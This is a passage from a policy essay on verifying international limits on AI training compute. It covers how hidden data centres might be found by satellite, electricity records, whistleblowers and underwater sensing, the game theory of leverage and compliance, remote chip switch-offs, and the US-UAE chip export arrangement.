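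A million hidden chips in one place would need about a gigawatt of electricity, which few states could conceal. Chip accounting limits how many chips a host can hide in total, and the search for buildings has to limit how many of those can be in one place.

### When the host makes its own chips

Without inspectors in the host's chip factories, the relying party has to estimate their output from outside, and the estimates have wide ranges. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. (The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, considerably more powerful than the H100.) The difference of 98,000 is more than enough for a hidden cluster that could threaten every limit in the table above.

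Access to the factory would narrow the range but leave room for cheating. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's output at 805,000 AI chips in 2025 and reported poor yields (the share of chips that work) at the Chinese foundry. A factory that throws away many chips can hide good ones among the scrap. If 55% of the chips worked and the factory reported 50%, the host would gain one undeclared chip for every ten it declared, or about 80,000 on that year's output. Inspectors would have to count and destroy the rejects, as they would with broken chips at a data centre.

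The relying party can also check the host's memory supply. Huawei's AI chip output depends on its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make at scale. But Epoch AI expects Chinese production to grow quickly, shrinking Nvidia's usable memory advantage over Huawei from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. As Chinese production grows, the relying party loses an outside record of what the host could have built.

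Secret chip factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think the plants that make frontier chips are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to change as the compute needed for dangerous models falls, but even then a hidden factory would be easier to find than the small data centres it supplied.

Domestic chips are harder to count at the factory, but they are easier to notice once running because they use more power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. That is about 2.1 kW for each H100-equivalent, twice the figure used above, so a hidden 10 MW site with these chips would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents.

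### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI finds data centres by collecting candidates from news reports, public records and earlier research, then confirming them with permits, company documents and satellite images. Horinger shows how much an outsider can learn this way about a site that nobody is hiding. Analysts estimated its size from its cooling equipment, company disclosures and what they knew of the chips. In August 2026 they judged that one building was in use because it looked finished and the fans on its cooling towers were blurred in the satellite image, meaning that they were turning. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the count of known Chinese clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is scarce.

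Data centres are recognisable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and normally has large water-cooled machinery, often with rows of cooling towers. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

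With 1,000 chips, the operator can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100 chips, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and the outdoor cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one test of detection at different sizes, and its results fit this pattern. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images as data centres or other buildings. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are still mostly detectable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and that detection gets much harder below that.

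This is thin evidence for a number that a treaty might depend on. The program would miss all four small sites if it could never find such sites, but it would also miss all four about 6% of the time if it could find half of them. A larger test could move the boundary in either direction. The test also provides no evidence about disguised sites, since researchers can score a classifier only on sites whose locations somebody already knows. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

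Electricity records can also help find undeclared data centres, which draw a high and steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A relying party could investigate a few hundred candidates but couldn't visit tens of thousands, and at 0.1 MW it would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses.

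The host's own utilities hold these records, so the relying party depends on the host for them. A host can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

Thermal satellite images might help to tell whether a suspicious building is busy. SatVu, which sells such images, says they show heat from industrial sites by day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK. But the heat could come from AI chips or from a cold store's refrigeration plant.

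### Sources inside the host country

Anyone who installs a facility's chips, maintains its cooling or repairs its network may reveal what the building's exterior doesn't. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents.

Whistleblowers are less useful for finding smaller sites because, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, these employ fewer people. Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance per year of telling the relying party. The chance that at least one person tells within a year is 87% with 200 people and 18% with 20. The 1% is invented, and people who work together don't decide independently, but the gap would remain under most other assumptions. A host trying to hide a forbidden run would benefit from splitting the work so that few people know its purpose.

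Interviews need the host's consent, and the host can choose or coach the staff. Interviews at declared sites are still useful because an inspector can ask which colleagues have left and where they went. Some proposals would have the parties monitor where AI researchers work. If a dozen specialists left declared laboratories at the same time, with no known new employer, that would be worth investigating.

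The smuggling cases show what journalists and prosecutors can find when a trade involves many people. Reporters located dozens of dealers in China, where selling the chips is legal, and several described their orders. A state building a secret cluster would have no reason to let its suppliers advertise, so the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling is probably too high for a government programme.

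Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications, but they would pick up little from the training itself, because the heavy traffic passes between chips inside the building, on a network the host can disconnect from the outside world. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can find underground equipment that satellites cannot detect, but only from close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

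| Source of evidence | Host's cooperation needed | How the host can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign makers' production and sales records | None | Buy through intermediaries |
| Records of the host's own chip factories | Access for inspectors | Understate output |
| Satellite images | None | Use small, underground or disguised sites |
| Aircraft and drones | Permission to fly over | Close the airspace |
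| Electricity records | Access to utilities' data | Generate power on site |
| Permits and company documents | None, if they are public | Stop publishing them |
| Ground sensors | Access near the site, unless agents plant them secretly | Dampen vibration |
| Intercepted communications | None | Disconnect the training network |
| Interviews | Consent, and access to staff | Choose or coach the staff |
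| Whistleblowers | None, but they need a safe channel | Tell few people; threaten those who know |

The methods fail in different ways, so a relying party gains most by combining them. A building with ordinary cooling may still have an unusual electricity bill, and a chip maker's sales records may list a company with no known data centre. Once several clues point to the same address, the relying party can ask for a challenge inspection.

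### What deliberate concealment changes

The 10 MW boundary assumes that the host isn't trying to hide facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if it is, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal. They consider their estimate for this case very uncertain because few researchers have studied it.

This is uncomfortable but perhaps manageable for the draft agreements with a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would need most of a year to reach that limit, and the relying party could keep looking during that time. The same site would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP within hours. A site with 1,000 chips would reach it within a month, and would be hard to find even if the host made no effort to hide it.

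The host can also avoid large sites. Scher and Thiergart describe a fleet of 100,000 chips split among 20 data centres of 5,000 chips each. Every site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would fall below the boundary in Clymer's test. Scher and Thiergart suggest that even a 30% higher cost from splitting the run wouldn't deter a state that had decided to cheat. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so a hidden fleet of constant computing power gets harder to find by its electricity use.

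Open searches already miss many sites of this kind, even when no one is trying to hide them. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that smaller data centres, below 100 MW, could add up to significant computing power. The 100 MW figure is ten times the size at which the classifier began to fail, so Clymer's boundary describes what a satellite image can show once someone looks at the right place, and finding that place in a large country is a separate problem.

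### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers have worried that a state could hide a cluster on the seabed, where no satellite would see it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model there and whether anyone would notice. They combined published figures on existing underwater sites with rough physical estimates, and took no measurements of their own.

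The underwater sites built so far are tiny by comparison. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers, drawing 240 kW, in a steel capsule off Orkney. It ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander is the only commercial operator. Its site off Hainan has capsules at a depth of about 35 metres, each with around 400 servers.

Power and cooling wouldn't stop a larger project. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, and undersea cables already carry gigawatts. Seawater cooling took only about 3% of total power in one Microsoft trial. The main obstacle is repair. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Many repairs consist of unplugging a network part, cleaning it and putting it back, which nobody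 can do inside a sealed capsule. Microsoft's servers failed at only an eighth of the usual rate, but that doesn't help with faults in the optical links, and the capsules contained no AI chips. A state could install many spares and accept a long delay, but this would make sense only if it cared more about concealment than cost or speed.

Once the cluster was running, its heat would be hard to see. Teague and colleagues assume 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Moving water carries the heat away, and they estimate the slowest current that would keep the surface from warming by more than 0.3 °C, about the size of natural variation:

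200 MW ÷ (4.0 × 10^6 J/m³K × 0.3 K × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Here 4.0 × 10^6 is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, 100 metres is the width of the cluster, and 10 metres is the depth over which the heat mixes. Coastal currents are usually faster than this. In a lake or sheltered bay, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which a satellite might detect, so a host that wanted to hide a cluster would avoid calm water. The sharper thermal satellites lack the infrared bands needed to measure sea temperature accurately.

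Listening works slightly better. Transformers in the capsules would hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, depending on the country's electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating listening device could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 km away, though their figure for its loudness at the source could be off by 15 decibels either way. Territorial waters extend 22 km from the coast, so the relying party would usually have to place its sensors inside them. It would then have to distinguish the capsules from ships, wind farms and pumping stations, which hum at the same frequencies. A single offshore wind turbine is probably louder than the whole cluster. An underwater drone with sonar could image the capsules clearly, but an alert host would probably detect the drone.

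The three researchers suggest that a host's refusal to allow seabed sensors or regular drone surveys would itself be suspicious, but any navy would have an honest reason to object to the sensors, because they would also detect its submarines.

Cameras and radar cannot see a running cluster 35 metres underwater, but its construction is much easier to detect. Teague and colleagues count about 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay heavy power cables, and they assume that a similar number of shipyards could build the capsules. Satellites can monitor the yards and track the ships, including those that switch off their tracking signals. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot repeatedly. The host would escape this surveillance if it had laid the cable before the agreement began, or if the work looked like part of an ordinary commercial project.

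Teague and colleagues consider cheating on the seabed much harder than cheating on land. A host could put the same chips in a mine with its own power supply and pass off the digging as mining. An ordinary industrial building would be better still, because lorry deliveries and visits by technicians would not attract attention. Such sites may be easier to detect in operation than undersea capsules, but building them leaves fewer traces. A relying party with limited resources should therefore watch the few ships and yards, which takes few resources, and spend most of its effort on land.

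## Arranging leverage on both sides

A relying party can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 chips, so it also has to ask whether the host would want to use one. That depends partly on leverage, meaning what each side would lose if the other stopped cooperating. A supplier has leverage over a host that is waiting for its next shipment, and the host has leverage over a supplier that has put money or machines on its territory. Two rivals who have both slowed down have leverage over each other, since either could speed up again.

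### When keeping a promise pays

A party that weighs only its own gains and losses will keep a promise if

G < p × L

where G is the gain from breaking it, p the chance that the other side catches the breach and answers it, and L the loss that follows. Two things have to happen for an answer: someone must notice the breach, and someone must then decide to act. Better monitoring raises only the chance of noticing.

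In an invented example, a forbidden training run is worth $20 billion to the host, and losing all future chip deliveries (L) would cost it $60 billion. Inspectors have a 70% chance of noticing the run, and the host believes there is an 80% chance that the supplier would then stop deliveries. The probability of losing deliveries (p) is therefore 0.56, and the expected loss (p × L) is $33.6 billion. This is more than the run is worth, so the host keeps its promise.

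The supplier has also promised to deliver the chips. It could gain 10 by breaking that promise, perhaps by selling them at home, but would lose 25 if the host withdrew its investments in response. The host will certainly notice a missing shipment, so the supplier only has to guess whether the host would then withdraw them.

| Situation | Chance of noticing | Chance of an answer | L | p × L | G | Result |
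|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host expects the supplier to act | 70% | 80% | 60 | 33.6 | 20 | Host keeps its promise |
| Host doubts that the supplier will act | 70% | 40% | 60 | 16.8 | 20 | Host breaks it |
| Host sees an even chance of losing deliveries anyway | 70% | 80% | 30 | 16.8 | 20 | Host breaks it |
| Supplier expects the host to act | 100% | 80% | 25 | 20 | 10 | Supplier keeps its promise |
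| Supplier doubts that the host will act | 100% | 30% | 25 | 7.5 | 10 | Supplier breaks it |

With these numbers, the host keeps its promise only if it thinks the chance of a response to cheating is at least 48%. It has an even chance of losing deliveries whatever it does, so complying gains it less and the threat to withhold chips loses half its force. A supplier that withholds chips over unrelated disputes therefore weakens its own threat against cheating.

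The condition assumes that the host keeps the gain even when it is caught, as it would if the run had already finished. If the response ends the run early, the host gains only when it goes undetected, and the condition becomes (1 − p) × G < p × L. For the host that doubts its supplier, p is 0.28, so the left side is 14.4, the right side is 16.8, and the host now keeps its promise. Stopping the run can therefore deter a host that an equally severe punishment after the run would not.

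Nobody can measure G, the host's gain from cheating, in dollars, and the host acts on its own estimates, which the relying party has to guess. If the host would keep its gain even when caught, and that gain is larger than its loss, no amount of monitoring will deter it, because p, the probability of detection, can't exceed 1. A government that thinks its survival depends on having the most capable AI may be in that position.

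### Two rivals who slow down together

An essay in Lawfare argues that the US-China AI race is misguided. It says participants believe that the winner will "rule the world" and that coming second could mean annihilation in a war against a rival with unassailable, AI-powered military dominance. Whether a joint slowdown can hold depends on how far each government shares these beliefs.

Let T be the value to one side of racing while the other has slowed down, R the value when both slow down, and P the value when both race. A side that cheats gets T if nobody notices in time, and P if the rival notices and speeds up too. Cheating is the worse choice when

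p > (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

which is the earlier condition with T − R as the gain and T − P as the loss. Here p is the chance that the rival notices and responds before the lead becomes decisive. The values below are again invented.

| What a government believes | T | R | P | Chance of a timely answer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead brings lasting dominance | 10 | 3 | 1 | 78% |
| A lead brings a modest advantage | 5 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
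| A lead brings a modest advantage, but an open race risks disaster | 5 | 3 | −5 | 20% |
| Even racing alone risks disaster | 2 | 3 | −5 | None |

It takes much less monitoring to hold a government to a slowdown if it fears an open race than if it expects to win one. Evidence about the dangers of AI could therefore improve compliance as much as better sensors would.

A government that believes even racing alone risks disaster has no wish to cheat, but it may still race for fear that the other side will. Suppose it would suffer a loss of 10 if it slowed down and the other side didn't. With the values in the last row, slowing down is then the better choice only if the government is more than 83% sure that the other side will slow down too. Inspections help here by reassuring an honest party, even though neither side intends to cheat.

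If a slowdown leaves the chips in place, the side that complies can resume training within days of noticing a breach, which makes its threat to respond credible. But a side that cheats can start just as quickly. Removing the chips lengthens the breakout time but also slows the response, so the parties have to choose between more warning and a faster response.

Mutual inspection gives both sides something to withdraw. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an AI Frontiers article, proposes inspectors who work beside the staff of laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware by hand. If one country expelled the inspectors, the other could do the same, and both would lose sight of each other's chips. That loss would matter to a government that fears a secret training run by its rival, but not much to one that has already finished a forbidden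 run of its own. Even then, the expulsion would clearly warn the other country.

The two governments would have to agree on a fair number of inspections for each side. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If their declared chip fleets were in the same ratio, China would need to make about seven times as many spot checks in the United States as the United States makes in China to have the same chance of noticing 1,000 missing chips. An equal number of checks would leave China with weaker evidence. I found no published US or Chinese position on this question.

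### Stopping deliveries leaves the installed chips running

A supplier's simplest answer to a breach is to send no more chips. To see how quickly this works, suppose that a host has 200,000 H100-equivalents, receives another 100,000 each year and loses 10% of its fleet each year to breakdowns. The fleet one year later is then

next year's fleet = 0.9 × this year's fleet + deliveries

The last column uses the same speed per chip as the earlier breakout times.

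| Years after the cut-off | Fleet if deliveries continue | Fleet if they stop | Time for the smaller fleet to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 143 days |
| 1 | 280,000 | 180,000 | 159 days |
| 2 | 352,000 | 162,000 | 176 days |
| 3 | 417,000 | 146,000 | 196 days |

After three years without chip deliveries, the host would have about a third of the fleet it had expected, but it could still complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under seven months. A run of 10^26 would take 20 days instead of 14. Stopping deliveries would punish the host by holding back its growth, but it would do almost nothing to prevent the run that prompted the cutoff.

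Cutting off a host's supply of new chips can be a severe punishment. If worldwide computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, a fleet that stays the same size will have a quarter of its former share of that capacity after 18 months. A host that wants to compete at the frontier would care about this much more than one that wants to finish a single run. But the host would keep the money it would have spent on chips, so its loss is only the value of the chips beyond their price.

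Withholding spare parts would make the fleet shrink faster, but the 10% already allows for some of this, and the host can strip some servers to repair others. If a quarter of the chips failed every year, the host would still have about 84,000 after three years. Withholding software updates would similarly deny the host security fixes and support for new kinds of models, but the version it has would keep running.

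The threat also weakens towards the end of a contract. Under a five-year agreement with equal annual deliveries, a host starting the last year can lose only a fifth of the agreed chips. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on each new batch well before the previous one arrives.

The US government already relies on future deliveries to control chips it has allowed to be exported. Under the November remote-access rule, a data centre needs a licence if it supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the requirement when their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the owner took no part in the original export.

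Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That should worry an operator that plans to expand, but one that already has all the chips it wants could ignore it. The BIS rule therefore adds threats against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. These threats increase the potential loss but don't shut down any machines.

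### Licences that run out

When an export licence is time-limited, deliveries stop unless the supplier's government decides to renew it. This makes the host more likely to believe a threat to cut off supply, because no one in that government has to decide to punish the host and overcome everyone who objects, as they would with a permanent licence. A time-limited licence still covers only new shipments, so it doesn't affect the chips already installed.

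Engineers could also build the time limit into the chip, so that it runs only with a valid permit signed by the supplier or a joint body. The permit has to expire before the chips could complete a forbidden run. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 chips would need permits lasting less than seven hours. Weekly permits would be short enough only for limits above about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what those chips can do in seven days. Renewals every few hours would give the supplier almost as much power as an off switch, and an ordinary network fault could stop the host's machines.

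### Switching chips off remotely

Remote switch-off affects chips that are already installed. In the numerical example, it deterred a host that would otherwise have cheated, because the training run would end before the host could profit from it. A supplier might also welcome a response between a diplomatic protest and an attack on the building.

The supplier also has reasons to be wary of an off switch. Anyone who stole the key could shut down every chip of that type, including those in the supplier's own country. Foreign buyers would have a reason to choose another manufacturer. The supplier's own companies may also be running chips in the host's territory, and they would lose that business if the switch shut down a whole site.

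The host's obvious objection is that the supplier could use the switch in a trade dispute or a war. Losing a data centre without warning does wide damage. When Iranian drones knocked out Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, banking apps and company services across the region went down, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. A false alarm could cause the same disruption for an honest host. Even the idea of a switch can damage trust, as it did when China became suspicious of Nvidia after American lawmakers proposed disabling chips remotely.

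A host might accept a switch anyway if it could get more chips in return. A supplier that can stop misuse later takes less risk in delivering now, and a host that intends to comply gives up little as long as it trusts the switch. The host could also insist on limits to what the switch does, such as having it only slow the links between chips, which would stop large-scale training but let the chips keep serving users.

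The parties could split the key between the supplier, the host and a neutral body, so that using it takes any two of the three. The supplier then couldn't shut down the host on its own, and the host couldn't block a justified shutdown on its own. The neutral body would have to decide quickly, within hours if the host has 100,000 chips and the limit is 10^24 FLOP.

All of this assumes that the switch works. A host that controls the building can block the shutdown command by unplugging the network cable. Expiring permits avoid this problem, because a disconnected chip stops when its permit runs out. But a host that could alter the chip's software or its clock might defeat either method, and current chips do not reliably protect their keys against a capable state. Until they do, the supplier can't rely on the switch, although the host still has reason to fear that it will work.

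### Money and machines on the other side's soil

A party can make its promise more believable by giving the other side control over something the party values. If a host's funds own shares in the supplier's companies, the supplier's government could freeze those shares if the host breaches the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026) reports that UAE funds, including the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, have discussed investing as much as $10 billion in OpenAI.

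Such a stake adds to what the host could lose, but freezing it would alarm other foreign investors and hurt a company that needs the money. Until there is a breach, the stake also gives the company a reason to speak up for the host in Washington. The $10 billion therefore raises L but lowers the chance of a response to a breach, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Facilities in the host's territory give the host leverage over the supplier. The host can cut their electricity or seize them if the supplier breaks its commitments. A supplier whose companies have built a great deal there will also be more reluctant to start a dispute.

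Companies have put some of this into contracts. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the agreement behind Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The agreement provides for financial penalties, arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts, and a joint compliance committee that is meant to meet every quarter. The U.S. and UAE governments contributed to the negotiations, but only the two companies are parties to the agreement. They have not published it, and it appears to cover only the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings.

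### The US-UAE bargain

The United States and the UAE have tried most of these instruments together, but in a trade and security arrangement that doesn't limit training compute. Many claims about the deal come from the press and need to be separated from the official terms.

#### What the governments have confirmed

The United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. The US Commerce Department confirmed part of the exchange in July 2026, when it announced that the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to "make matching investments" in building AI infrastructure in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The announcement gives no amount.

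In November 2025, the department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state company. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and urged the department to publish them. The UAE's ambassador welcomed the decision and mentioned his country's investments in American data centres and chip factories, but named no specific security condition (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

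The July 2026 rule moved the UAE into the export-control group that contains close US allies. Advanced AI chips still require a licence there, with exceptions for UAE government agencies, eight American companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* notes that the change widened access to exceptions that carry conditions, and that press coverage wrongly described it as making such goods licence-free.

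G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep it. The Federal Register text sets no expiry date for the UAE's government agencies or the American companies, and no ceiling on the number of chips.

#### What rests on press reports

The best-known figure, 500,000 advanced chips a year, comes from reports of a preliminary agreement. Chavez writes that G42 was expected to receive 100,000 and American companies operating in the UAE 400,000, with the duration uncertain. He also lists the licence conditions people expected in 2025: bans on Chinese technology and personnel, detailed logs, audits and US inspection rights. The July rule contains none of these for chips that G42 buys under its exemption.

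The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of capacity takes about 500,000 chips, so the full quota would add roughly a gigawatt a year in the UAE. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of a gigawatt at $50 billion or more. At that cost, G42's 100,000 chips would require about $10 billion of facilities a year. If the match were one to one, which the official text doesn't state, the UAE would have to invest the same amount in the United States.

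Deliveries fell far short of this. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that disputes inside the US government slowed the licences and that only a first batch, of unknown size, had reached G42 before the July rule. That batch arrived in May 2026, a year after the framework, according to *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* in Middle East AI News, an AI-assisted newsletter that cites the ambassador. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE on its investment pledges.

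The delay shows that a supplier has leverage before the chips ship. But if the reports are right, Washington used some of that leverage to obtain investment, which left less for enforcing security rules. A host that may lose chips over a late investment also has less to gain from following those rules.

G42's future ownership is unsettled. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised to make it a US company, mostly owned by American investors. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), export-control experts say they have never seen such a requirement and don't know what would satisfy it. G42 might have to register in an American state or sell a majority stake. One of its main offers to foreign governments is computing that US law can't reach. A sale would weaken that offer, because American warrants apply to US companies' data wherever it is stored.

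Lawyers and analysts quoted or cited by EnterpriseAM say the April deadline could be a checkpoint in case chips reach China, leverage in talks over the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge, or a step towards an American stake in G42. Only the checkpoint would make renewal depend on how G42 handles the chips.

Just Security argues that the US gave away control over compute and got little in return. It warns that the exemption removed licence limits on Chinese companies' remote use of computing in the UAE. The criticism is strong for the period from July to November. Since then, the remote-access rule has limited such use worldwide. G42's exemption expressly does not override the part of the regulations containing this rule, so G42 apparently has to obey it. Just Security also gives no weight to the April expiry, which returns some control to Washington if officials are willing to use it.

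### What the war with Iran changed

The day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit American data centres in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports direct strikes on two Amazon sites in the UAE and damage to another in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore its services in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, and had exhausted every option for recovering data that Bahraini customers hadn't moved before the site went offline.

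The war helped the UAE win looser US controls. The July rule cites the UAE's "key role" in advancing US interests during the campaign, which has nothing to do with how well G42 protects chips. The war also made it harder for the US to punish G42 later, because cutting it off would now mean quarrelling with a wartime partner that hosts American bases.

The effects are mixed. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* quotes an executive of a state-owned AI company who says that work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", and reports that the first 200 megawatts are nearly finished. But OpenAI, which was to take a fifth of the wider campus, had still not signed a lease when The Wall Street Journal reported on the project in September. Just Security calculated that building in the UAE probably earns less than building in the United States, assuming a six-month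 delay, 10% higher construction costs outside the computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment a year. It calls these assumptions conservative.

If American companies build less, the UAE will hold fewer American assets and have less to retaliate with. An attacker outside the agreement can also destroy the assets the two sides have pledged to each other. Iran has published a list of possible targets that includes G42 as well as American firms.

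The war may make checking harder too. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) cites six people who say that the government is revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus. One option is a network of smaller data centres across the country, and officials have also suggested building underground. Both would protect the chips, but inspectors would have more sites to visit and satellite images would show less. A host that feared missiles would have facilities much like those of a host that wanted to hide something.

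### Why the leverage may fail

A host that a supplier can cut off has good reason to build its own supply. Home production lowers L by replacing part of what the host would lose. In the first example, p × L was 33.6 against a gain of 20. If domestic chips could replace 40% of the loss, p × L would fall to about 20.2, barely enough to deter the host. At 50%, it would fall below the gain, and the threat would no longer deter. Every use of the threat, and perhaps every public discussion of a remote switch, gives the host more reason to build domestic factories.

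China is already far along in reducing its dependence on foreign chips. The UAE has diversified by other means. Just Security notes that MGX has put more money into a data centre near Paris anchored by the French AI company Mistral, and interprets this as interest in technology outside the American and Chinese systems. A supplier can slow the process by selling chips that are much better than the host could make and by not threatening to withdraw them over minor disputes. These measures only delay the problem, and the restraint also weakens the supplier's leverage, because hosts will eventually stop expecting a cutoff if the supplier never cuts anyone off.

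When the host makes its own chips, the relying party also has no outside sales records to check. An agreement that depends on chip supply should therefore settle the terms of access to the host's chip factories early, while the host still needs imports and has a reason to grant it.

The supplier may also be unwilling to enforce. In the UAE's case, EnterpriseAM notes that Microsoft and the investment firm Silver Lake own part of G42 and have influence in Washington. The UAE has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while AI companies are supporting the American stock market. Just Security adds that, before the chip approvals of November 2025, the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but a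 host could reasonably conclude from these ties that the American response to a breach would be mild.

Disagreement inside the supplier's government has a similar effect. When BIS announced the November rule, it attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that this reflects a split between agencies over whether to issue it. The law firm also notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, and had supported a bill to extend its powers. A data centre could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

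The parties can reduce these doubts by agreeing in advance how to respond to a breach. They could publish the conditions for each delivery, so that everyone can see when a supplier ignores a violation. Penalties could start with one delayed shipment, since a supplier is more likely to impose a penalty if its own companies lose little from it. Licences could expire automatically, as G42's exemption does. However, that exemption has no published criteria for renewal, so G42 can't know what it must do to keep it. If BIS renews it in April without giving reasons, other hosts will learn little about whether compliance is rewarded.

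## When the host or the supplier refuses to help

Leverage works only against a breach that somebody can establish, and a host can prevent anyone from establishing one by turning inspectors away, withholding records or blocking an investigation. A supplier can also refuse to cooperate, by holding back the chips and software it promised, and so can a state that runs a shared facility. The other side has to respond before it knows the reason for the refusal. If the parties haven't agreed beforehand on the consequences of a refusal, they will be arguing about procedure while the chips keep running.

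### Why an honest host may say no

Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors for much of the 1990s, and many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of 2003, an American-led team searched the country, found no stockpiles and reported that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had lied for years about its past programmes, but Saddam Hussein also had reasons to obstruct inspectors other than hiding weapons. He feared that inspectors who saw his palaces and security services would help the United States to overthrow him, and he wanted Iran to believe that he might still be armed. The first fear had some basis, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

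Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use Iraq as one of their cases in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). They argue that arms control needs monitoring that reveals enough to reassure a rival but not so much that it endangers the state under observation. Where no amount of monitoring does both, two states that would each prefer a limit still end up without one. A simplified version of the argument uses m for the amount of access, d(m) for the chance that inspectors notice a breach, and e(m) for the harm the host suffers from what they learn. If D is the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating, and V is what the agreement is worth to the host, an agreement is possible only if some m satisfies

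d(m) ≥ D and e(m) ≤ V

Both d and e rise with m, so extra access makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

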